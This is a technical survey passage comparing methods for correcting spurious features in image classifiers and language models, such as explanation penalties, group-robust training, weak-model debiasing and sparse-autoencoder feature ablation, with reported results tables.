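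CFKD had one important advantage. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with equally large groups, yet the researchers gave last-layer retraining no extra pictures because that would have been unfair to the other methods. A real expert might also make different mistakes. The results show how well generated counterexamples can work with a reliable teacher, but they don't establish what CFKD can achieve from the original 1,000 pictures alone.

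The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Retraining with P-ClArC usually took one or two minutes. Group DRO needed several hundred passes through the data but never took more than two hours. CFKD needed the most computation because it had to train an image generator and then produce four counterfactuals for every training and validation image.

### When SpRAy supplies the group labels

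Developers rarely have labels for the spurious feature, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which sorts a network's heatmaps into groups. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table gives average group accuracy with correct labels, then with SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
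| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most scores fell, including RR-ClArC's, which dropped 12 points on symmetric Smiling and 11 on Follicles, where it left the network worse than before correction. CFKD needs no group labels, so its scores stayed the same, and it had the highest score on every dataset in the table except Camelyon17.

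SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on Squares, where the spurious feature is simple and covers most of the picture, but much worse elsewhere. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 pictures into a group that should have had 10, and only six of the 30 belonged there. The watermark was harder to detect than the tag on the horse pictures, because every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

SpRAy also found features the researchers weren't looking for. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of them, which by chance appeared in only one class, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. These may be real spurious features that a developer would want to know about, but finding them didn't help correct the feature under study.

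Even these results may be optimistic. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers picked out the clusters by hand, already knowing what the spurious feature was. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

### Choosing a model with two validation pictures

The Squares results give a rough idea of how much chance affects the scores. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost the same as the correct ones, yet changing from one set to the other raised RR-ClArC's score by 7 points on the symmetric version and lowered P-ClArC's by 9 on the asymmetric version. A gap of that size between two methods on a single dataset may therefore be very weak evidence that one is better. The study also corrected only one network per dataset, so it did not directly measure how much scores vary between training runs.

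Much of this variation comes from choosing the final model. For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried many combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. But when a group has only two images, classifying one more of them correctly raises the four-group average by 12.5 percentage points.

Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose every setting produces a network that gets new counterexamples right 30% of the time. The symmetric validation sets contain four counterexamples, so the chance that a network gets them all right is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. With 200 settings, the chance that at least one network does so is about 80% if their results are independent. Real settings produce similar networks, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer could still choose a network that was merely lucky.

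The study contains several such cases. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation pictures when applied after the first layer, but best on the test pictures when applied after the sixth. On Follicles, estimating the spurious direction another way would have given 81.1% instead of 76.6%. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the 20 versions of RR-ClArC with the best validation scores varied widely on the test. The researchers' rule selected one that scored 57.0%, although another of the 20 did about as well as the version chosen with correct labels.

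Group DRO and last-layer retraining have fewer settings, so there were fewer chances to select a network that did well by chance. This may be why Group DRO gave steadier results, though its gains were smaller. CFKD avoided this problem by using feedback accuracy, the share of its counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, but this again requires a good teacher.

These results all come from two-class image tasks with one known spurious feature and a small network. They are most relevant to fields such as medicine, where counterexamples may be this rare. A developer with a few hundred counterexamples could expect the simpler methods to work better than they did here.

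### Tests of the original penalty

*A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) provides a common framework for methods of explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations. These methods differ in motivation and technical details. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) cites this paper and the work of Rieger and colleagues as evidence that explanation penalties often do no better than training on labels alone, and sometimes do worse.

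That summary is too sweeping, because Rieger and colleagues found that the gradient penalty failed on coloured digits but worked well against a grey patch. Tao and Shokri were also proposing a rival method, but they tested the 2017 penalty themselves, training 30 networks for each setting, and found that it rarely beat training on labels alone.

One of their tasks was to distinguish drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. The annotations marked a small area containing the point or curve of the head. To check whether the networks had learned the shape, the researchers tested them on plain triangles and circles. The table gives accuracy in percent when both classes were equally common in training.

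| Training pictures | Labels only | 2017 penalty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 100 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

The new method alternates between ordinary training and a step that adjusts an extra layer to make the network's features for the whole picture more like its features for the marked area alone. Tao and Shokri keep the steps separate because the gradients of an ordinary loss and an explanation penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions. They also argue that discouraging wrong reasons doesn't teach a model the right one.

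The method clearly helped with small, balanced training sets. But when there were 1,000 pictures and one class was nine times as common as the other, all three approaches scored between 82% and 84%. These comparisons vary the number of pictures and the balance of the classes but not the strength of a spurious feature, so they are better evidence about learning from little data than about correcting a Clever Hans predictor.

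*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests the 2017 penalty more directly. The networks had to decide whether a picture contained one cross or two. In the training pictures, a small box in the lower left or right corner also indicated the answer, but in the validation and test pictures the corners were swapped. With ordinary training, the networks relied on the box and ranked the test pictures in almost exactly the wrong order.

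The researchers marked everything outside the crosses as irrelevant. The 2017 penalty then stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best performance. A similar gradient penalty, GradMask, had the same problem. Both penalties helped less than some of the alternatives.

### Do better heatmaps bring better generalisation?

Viviano and colleagues began with the common assumption that a network that generalises well will also have heatmaps that highlight the right parts of the picture. If so, a correction that improves one should improve the other. To score a heatmap, they kept as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the expert's mask contained, then divided the number of pixels the two shared by the total number in either. If both contain 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

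With the crosses, networks that had better heatmaps did generalise better, except under one method. The researchers trained some networks on pictures with all the pixels outside the crosses shuffled, so these networks never saw the box during training. The networks generalised well, but their heatmaps still highlighted the box when it appeared in test pictures, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

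Viviano and colleagues combined public collections of real medical images so that a disease was correlated with the place where the image was taken, or with the angle of view, and then changed this correlation in the test data. Training with expert masks improved accuracy on the changed test data, but the networks whose heatmaps best matched the masks did not consistently generalise best.

The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the picture. If one hospital's images have higher contrast, for example, this affects the diseased tissue as much as the background, and no mask can separate them. A correction that works on a direction inside the network does not have this limitation. In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, the spurious feature in Camelyon17 was a colour cast over the whole picture, and RR-ClArC raised the average group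 accuracy on the symmetric version from 55.3% to 81.3%. But it failed on the asymmetric version, so the advantage is not reliable.

### Irrelevant cues that helped as much as relevant ones

When training on explanations improves accuracy, the explanations may not be the reason, because an extra term in the loss can change training in other ways. To check, researchers can replace the explanations with meaningless ones and see whether the improvement disappears. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did this for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about a picture.

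VQA models often answer from the question alone. If most questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", a model can learn to answer "yellow" without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this problem because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test data.

HINT and SCR are meant to make models rely on the right part of an image. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region. HINT penalises a model when its ranking of the regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the most important region.

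Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with the usual human cues, with the human scores reversed so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and with random cues. In one version, the random cues changed on every pass through the data. The table gives percent accuracy on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
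| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The test scores with human, irrelevant and random cues are almost identical, and the differences are not statistically significant. The models also tended to get the same questions right. For HINT, the versions with human cues and with meaningless cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% to 92% of the test questions.

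All versions lost accuracy on the training data, which suggests another explanation for the gain. The extra loss may have made the models less likely to default to common answers, which helps when the common answers differ between training and test data but should lower accuracy when they stay the same. They stay the same in VQAv2, where accuracy on validation questions fell from 64.4% to 61.3% when either method was used with human cues.

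To test the idea further, Shrestha and colleagues designed a penalty that uses no cues at all. It treats every possible answer, including the correct one, as wrong. For a correct answer with probability p, the ordinary loss is −log p, which is lowest at p = 1. With the penalty, the loss becomes

−log p − log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The model can therefore no longer reduce its loss by becoming more and more confident. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on the test, about the same as the methods that use human cues.

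Compared with irrelevant or random cues, human cues slightly improved the models' explanations but not their accuracy. With human cues, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of the questions that HINT answered correctly and 80% of those that SCR answered correctly. Both rates are high, but they were even higher with irrelevant or random cues.

Reich and Schultz argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such tests are unfair to these methods, because the models work from an imperfect description of the picture, which often lacks the object the question is about. Training a model to rely on the right region can't help if the region's description is wrong. This might explain why human cues did no better than random ones, but it doesn't explain the eight-point accuracy gain from random cues, which is the main reason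 to doubt the original claims for these methods.

The results for HINT and SCR don't apply directly to the 2017 penalty, because those methods encourage models to use relevant regions, whereas the penalty discourages them from using irrelevant ones. But the same check would be useful for any explanation penalty. For RR-ClArC, for instance, researchers could penalise a random direction of the same length and see how much of the improvement remains. Delzer and Bender did not include such a control.

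### How a penalty can change the explanation but not the behaviour

An explanation penalty acts on a number computed from the model, such as a gradient, and training may reduce that number while the model keeps using the spurious feature. The earlier classifier, with a weight of 1 on a horse's outline and 2 on a tag, gave a tagged horse a score of 3, and its explanation penalty was 3.28 before multiplying by λ₁. Suppose the tag covers 100 pixels, each of which is 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it isn't. Suppose also that a pixel just outside the mask is bright whenever there is a tag, perhaps because the annotator drew the mask too small.

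| How the classifier uses the tag | Explanation penalty | Drop in score without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 on one marked pixel | 3.28 | 2 |
| Weight of 0.02 on each of the 100 marked pixels | 0.033 | 2 |
| Weight of 2 on the unmarked pixel | 0 | 2 |

All three classifiers give the same answer on every picture in which these pixels appear and disappear together. Spreading the weight makes the penalty a hundred times smaller because the penalty squares each gradient before summing. A large enough λ₁ would still push the small weights down. No value of λ₁ helps in the third case, where the heatmap would also show nothing inside the mask.

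More generally, let t be a marked pixel and u an unmarked one that always has the same value as t. Adding c(u − t) to a model's score doesn't change the score of any real picture, because u − t is always zero. But it lowers the gradient at t by c and raises the gradient at u by c, so anyone who can train the model can choose the gradient at t. Real pictures have many pixels that vary together, so many such changes are possible. Someone could use them to hide a model's reliance on a feature, and a penalty could also hide it unintentionally.

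An alternative is to change the irrelevant part of the input and penalise the resulting change in the model. Viviano and colleagues tested a penalty of this type, which they call ActDiff. For each picture x, they make a copy x′ in which they shuffle the pixels outside the expert's mask, and they add

λ · ‖o(x) − o(x′)‖

to the loss, where o is the activity in one layer of the network and the bars measure the distance between the two lists of values. Training with this term teaches the network to respond to both pictures in the same way. On the crosses, it learned the task and avoided the unstable training seen with the two gradient penalties.

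In the example, removing the whole tag changes the score by 2 whether the weight sits on one marked pixel or is spread over a hundred, so spreading it makes no difference. The approach also handles functions that are flat near the training examples but change between them, because it compares two separate inputs instead of measuring the slope at one. It does not protect against a bad mask, because the third classifier's score stays the same if the marked pixels change while the unmarked one stays bright. The results also depend on what replaces the tag, since a model that ignores shuffled pixels might still respond to a different tag.

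### Tabular data and other recent methods

With tabular data, where a developer can simply delete a spurious column, the harder problem is deciding which columns should count. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, use an algorithm that searches the data for likely causes of a medical outcome, then penalise the model for relying on anything else. Their penalty is

λ · (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j |x_ij · ∂f/∂x_ij| · (1 − A_j),

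where N is the number of patients, x_ij is the value of feature j for patient i, and A_j is 1 if the algorithm selected the feature and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each gradient by the value of the input makes the penalty less dependent on units than the 2017 version.

They first tested it on artificial data with two causes of the outcome, a symptom of the outcome, a spurious feature and pure noise. The spurious feature predicted the outcome in the training data but not in the test data. The table gives median F1 scores from three generated datasets.

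| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| The same, with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| The same, with weight decay and early stopping | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the new penalty | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression, selected causes only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, with the new penalty | 0.68 | 0.71 |

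Bhasker and colleagues found that the penalty moved importance away from the spurious feature and towards the two causes. The network's training score became a better guide to its test score, which helps a developer who has no shifted data to test on. But the test score was no higher than the plain network's, and for logistic regression it was lower.

This may be partly because of what they chose to penalise. The penalty discourages the model from using the symptom as well as the spurious feature, because the symptom is not a cause of the outcome. But the symptom's relation to the outcome is the same in the training and test data. Its values are centred on 2 for patients with the outcome and −2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1, so checking whether it is above zero would classify about 98% of patients correctly. A doctor might well want a diagnostic model to use such a symptom.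 Penalising useful, stable features because they are not causes reduces accuracy without making the model more reliable.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. In the first, the task was to detect high blood pressure in 100 simulated patients. With a strong penalty, the network favoured the two true causes but scored 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network with weight decay and early stopping. With a weaker penalty, it also used other measurements and scored 0.67. In the second, on records of 500 real hospital patients, Bhasker and colleagues report competitive accuracy in predicting deaths. The training and test patients came from the same collection, so this does not show whether the model would be as accurate at another hospital.

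Other recent methods try to avoid the need for annotation. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, present a way to find and correct spurious features without labels for them in transformers, the type of network that most current language models use. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, address cases where retraining the model or collecting more data is impractical. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the first one's activity into many features. Four researchers worked on both papers, and both teams tested their own methods, as Tao and Shokri and Bhasker and colleagues did.

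## How well has training on explanations worked for language models?

People usually explain their judgement of a text by pointing to particular words. An annotator who calls a film review negative might mark "dull" and "overlong" as the reasons. These marks show which parts of the input should matter, the reverse of an annotation mask. Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on the right features, but most methods for text train the model to give high attributions to the marked words and low ones to the rest.

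### Matching attributions to the words people mark

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared many versions of this method. All of them minimise

task loss + λ · Φ(r̂, r),

where r̂ lists the attribution of each word for the correct class, r has a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word, and Φ measures how far the two lists differ. The researchers tried three kinds of attribution. One multiplies each input by its gradient. Another uses attention weights, which set how much information a transformer takes from each word in a given layer. For the third, they trained an additional component to produce the scores.

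They also tried six choices of Φ, the criterion for comparing the model's attributions with the annotator's marks. Suppose an annotator marks only "dull" in "The plot is dull", and the model's attributions for the four words are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With a target of 1 for marked words and 0 for unmarked ones, the mean absolute error is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.35. A looser criterion requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. Its penalty here is (0.3 / 0.4 − 1)² = 0.0625, which falls to zero once the score for "dull" reaches 0.4.

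The sentiment classifiers learned from short film reviews, and the NLI models from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which workers explained each label. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and the F1 score averaged over the classes for NLI. Both are percentages averaged over three runs. "Familiar" data come from the same source as the training data.

| Training | Short film reviews (familiar) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
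|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Trained component, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

Training on explanations made almost no difference on familiar film reviews, where all 18 versions scored between 93.8% and 94.9%. On the long reviews, they ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, so a developer with only familiar data could not tell the helpful versions from the harmful ones. A method that works on one task may also fail on another. The ranking criterion with input times gradient gave the best result on MNLI but lowered accuracy on all three kinds of unfamiliar review.

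Joshi and colleagues also tested models on contrast sets, which make small edits that change a text's meaning, such as replacing "one dog" with "three dogs". A model is consistent on an example if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. For sentiment, training with attention and absolute error raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.3%. For NLI, training with input times gradient and the ranking criterion raised accuracy on the edited pairs from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency stayed at about 16%.

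Marking words in every review takes a lot of work, so the researchers also tried marking the words that appeared in existing lists of sentiment terms. With input times gradient and absolute error, this gave 95.8% on the long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for marks made separately for each review. The lists did less well on artificial tests of specific skills, such as handling negation. Only one of the versions trained on them failed these tests less often on average than the model trained on labels alone.

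### Human explanations in language inference

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei tested the idea on NLI with many more training runs in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021). In one e-SNLI example, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". A worker explained the contradiction by writing that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The explanation shares the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" with the two sentences, so these become the marked words.

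A transformer computes several sets of attention weights in each layer, and researchers call the part that computes one set a head. The weights in a set add up to 1, so the researchers divided the marks to make them add up to 1 as well. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, which makes four marked words with a target weight of 0.25 each. They then added the term

(λ / H) · Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²,

where a_hi is the weight that head h gives to word i, d_i is the target, and H is the number of heads they trained this way. They applied it to BERT's last layer, using the weights that feed into its prediction. It worked best on three of the 12 heads, perhaps because the others have different functions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 runs.

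| Test data | Labels only | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI, pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | +0.88 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

Accuracy rose on both familiar and shifted data, though not on ANLI. The gains are small, and 58% on HANS is still close to chance. The improvement on MNLI is also much smaller than the best one Joshi and colleagues found. Their NLI model started with an F1 score of only 46.2 on MNLI. The two studies used different measures, but the starting points are so far apart that the larger gain may partly reflect a weak original model with more room to improve.

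Stacey and colleagues also ran the kind of control that had undermined the visual question answering methods, shuffling the target weights among the words of each sentence. This keeps the extra loss but removes the information in the explanations. Accuracy fell to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on its hard pairs, below that of the model trained on labels alone. The content of these explanations therefore mattered, whereas the content of the human cues in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments did not.

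Supervising all 12 attention heads with explanations also raised the share of the model's attention on the premise and the marker after it from 23% to 51%. This would fit with the larger gain on pairs that a model can't solve from the hypothesis alone, but it is weak evidence by itself because the researchers trained the attention weights directly.

### Attention that matches while the classifier stays the same

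Testing whether a classifier relies more on the marked words requires an attribution method that was not used in training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran this test for sentiment, using short film reviews and the same type of network as Joshi and colleagues. They measured how often an attribution method scores a marked word above an unmarked one, where 50% is chance. ALTI and DecompX are attribution methods that follow information through all of a network's layers. The last two columns give F1 scores, and all figures are averages over 15 runs, in percent.

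| Training | Agreement with marks: last-layer attention | Agreement: ALTI | Agreement: DecompX | Short film reviews (familiar) | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Last-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Last-layer attention, close match required | 87.6 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Attention over all layers, close match required | 63.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

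Ordinary explanation training more than doubled the agreement between last-layer attention and the marks, but agreement rose only slightly when measured with ALTI and not at all when measured with DecompX. This can happen because each transformer layer mixes information between words. By the last layer, the position of "dull" may hold information from the whole sentence, so a network can take most of its information from that position and still use the same words as before.

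Ferreira and colleagues next required the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value they could reach. With last-layer attention, this again changed little elsewhere in the network. When they combined attention across all layers, every attribution method agreed much better with the human marks, so the classifier probably relied more on the marked words. But its score fell by about three points on familiar reviews and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of four unfamiliar collections.

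The training that improved results on new reviews hardly changed which words the classifier used, and results got worse when training did change them. Agreement with the marks also didn't predict which runs would do well on unfamiliar data. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to cause the improvement. The average gain came largely from having fewer bad runs, which also helps explain why the gain on long film reviews was only 2.1 points here, compared with 6.3 in the three runs of Joshi and colleagues.

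The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the marked words were the wrong ones to use. The researchers required a very close match, and a classifier may need some of the unmarked words for context. The marks in the training reviews also came from an automatic rule. Because the study did not involve a known spurious feature, it tests whether explanations change what a classifier uses, but not whether they can correct a Clever Hans predictor.

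### Training alongside a weak model

The most common correction for NLI needs no explanations of individual examples. Instead, the developer trains a weak model that can use only the spurious feature, and then trains the main model together with it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe several ways of combining the two. In the simplest, they multiply the probabilities p_c and b_c that the main and weak models give to each class c, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

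p̂_c = p_c · b_c / Σ_k p_k · b_k.

The weak model stays fixed while the main model trains on the loss −log p̂ for the correct class. At test time, the developer uses the main model alone.

Suppose that every word of a hypothesis appears in the premise, and the weak model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "entailment" and 0.1 to each of the other two labels. At the start, the main model assigns one third to each label. Raising the main model's score for the correct label lowers the loss at the rate 1 − p̂, so 1 − p̂ measures how much the main model learns from the example.

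| Correct label | Rate without the weak model | Rate with the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The main model learns less from pairs that the overlap rule labels correctly and more from the exceptions. Reweighting, a simpler alternative, multiplies the ordinary loss on each example by one minus the weak model's probability for the correct label. In this example, the weights are 0.2 for the pair the rule labels correctly and 0.9 for the exception.

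The product has a justification in probability theory. If the spurious feature and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, then

p(label | input) ∝ p(label | rest) · p(label | spurious feature) / p(label).

The weak model supplies the second factor, so the main model should learn the first. The last factor, p(label), makes no difference when the labels are equally common.

This independence often fails. In one experiment, researchers added two tokens to each hypothesis. The first, at the start, usually indicated the label, and the second, at the end, showed whether the first was reliable. The weak model received only the first token. When that token was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract the weak model's prediction from its own. On test data where the first token was random, the main model gave the label that token indicated an average probability of 22.5%,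 whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%.

To prevent this, the researchers let the main model learn how much weight to give the weak model for each input, replacing log b in the combination with g(x) · log b. This raised accuracy on the test data from 71.9% to 75.8%, while a model trained with random tokens from the start scored 78.9%. But the correction turns off if g(x) shrinks to zero, which can happen in training, so a further version adds a penalty that keeps the weak model's contribution from becoming negligible.

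For HANS, the weak model was a linear classifier that used five measures of overlap, such as whether the hypothesis appears as an unbroken string in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for an older network similar to ESIM.

| Training on MNLI | BERT, HANS | BERT, MNLI | Older network, HANS | Older network, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 | 50.6 | 78.7 |
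| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 | 52.9 | 77.0 |
| Product | 67.9 | 83.0 | 53.7 | 76.6 |
| Learned weight | 64.0 | 84.3 | 51.7 | 78.1 |
| Learned weight with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 | 53.4 | 74.5 |

Reweighting, the simplest method, worked best for BERT, raising its HANS score by 6.8 points and lowering its MNLI score by 0.7. The older network gained about three points at most and lost more on ordinary data. These gains are larger than those Stacey and colleagues got from human explanations, but they trained on SNLI and their method did not target overlap. The weak-model approach also scored far below the near-perfect results that McCoy and colleagues obtained by adding examples from the HANS templates.

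Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer saw large differences between BERT runs on HANS, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. They also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty in the last row, which makes that version look better than it would for a developer without that data. On VQA-CPv2, a visual question answering test, the learned weight raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% without such tuning. But VQA-CPv2 is a lenient test, since Shrestha and colleagues got a similar gain from a penalty that used no information about the spurious feature.

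The method can also discard useful training signal. If the weak model already gets an example right, the main model learns little from it about the intended solution. Reweighting also has no counterexamples to emphasise if a spurious feature has no exceptions in the training data.

### The overlap cue is easier to find after correction

A better HANS score might mean that the network has stopped computing word overlap. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested this by training a probe to predict from BERT's internal representation whether a sentence pair has full overlap. Half the pairs had full overlap, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

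They also measured compression, which is how much a probe reduces the number of bits needed to encode the overlap labels. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. A good probe makes most labels predictable, so they take fewer bits. The researchers trained the probe on growing portions of the data and counted the bits needed for each new portion, so a probe that needed many examples scored worse. A compression of 4 means that the labels took a quarter of the bits they would take without a probe.

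The table includes two more ways of using a weak model. Focal loss is a form of reweighting that multiplies the loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the weak model's probability for the correct label and γ controls the strength of the reweighting. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, but with less confidence on examples where b is high.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Compression | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
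|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on MNLI | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
| BERT, ordinary training on MNLI | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product | 91.7% | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 92.3% | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, with a small BERT as the weak model | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Overlap was easier to extract from all three corrected models than from the ordinary one. The model with the best HANS score also had the highest compression. For the narrower subsequence heuristic, another version of focal loss also raised both accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs, from 6.5% to 57.6%, and compression, from 3.2 to 4.7.

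The result shows that a better HANS score doesn't mean the spurious feature has disappeared from the network. It doesn't show that the corrected models rely on overlap more, because a decoder can't establish whether a model uses the information it finds. A model may even need to detect overlap to avoid being misled by it, although the probes can't confirm this. In the experiment with artificial tokens, the main model similarly had to compute the weak model's cue to subtract its prediction.

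Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found the same pattern on MNLI for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation. Their explanation is that these methods change which label the model associates with the spurious feature but leave the feature in the representation. The evidence on SNLI was less uniform, as all three methods raised compression for overlap but two slightly lowered the probe's accuracy.

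Lyu and colleagues tried to remove the feature itself with contrastive learning. For an entailed pair with full word overlap, the method looks for another entailed pair that differs in the spurious feature, such as one with few shared words, and moves the representations of the two pairs closer together. It also looks for a pair with a different label but similar overlap, and pushes that pair's representation away. A weak model again helps select the examples, so nobody has to mark the overlapping pairs by hand.

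On MNLI, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 88.8% to 85.4% for overlap and from 85.4% to 80.3% for negation words. The representations had changed in the intended direction, but only slightly, since a probe could still detect overlap far more often than chance. Lyu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on shifted data, with no loss on familiar data.

### Removing unwanted concepts by hand

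*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets a person see what it removes from a model's representation, which contrastive learning does not. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in a language model's activity, then identify the ones that most affect a classifier's output. A person reads examples of text that activate each of these features and decides whether it should matter. The researchers then switch off the rejected features.

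One test used short biographies and a classifier that had to predict each person's profession. Gender and profession always went together in the training data, so the labels did not determine which one the classifier was meant to use. Switching off features related to gender made the classifier rely much more on profession, without needing any biographies in which the two differed. The method can therefore help when the training data contains no exceptions for reweighting to use. But it depends on finding features that a person can interpret, and on that person recognising the unwanted ones.

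Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, corrects the model during training. Researchers first find directions in the model's activity that represent unwanted concepts. They then remove the activity along those directions during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task in another way. This removal resembles the projection in P-ClArC.

After training, the developer can leave the projection out, because the model has learned to do the task without that direction. Casademunt and colleagues found that this method could change how a model generalised without changing its training data. But like P-ClArC, the method can remove part of a useful concept, and a spurious feature can survive in directions that nobody identified.

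### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a developer can give feedback on the steps as well as the final answer. Suppose the problem is to find the cost of two pens at £2 each. A model that adds the number of pens to the price gets the correct answer, £4. Five pens at £2 each cost £10, but the same method gives £7. A developer who rewards only the final answer would reward the first solution, even though its method is wrong, but one who gives feedback on the steps would reject it.

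In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps. They measured how often models got the wrong answer and how often a correct answer came with faulty reasoning. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and it required less labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required either feedback on steps or a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) whose scores resembled that feedback.

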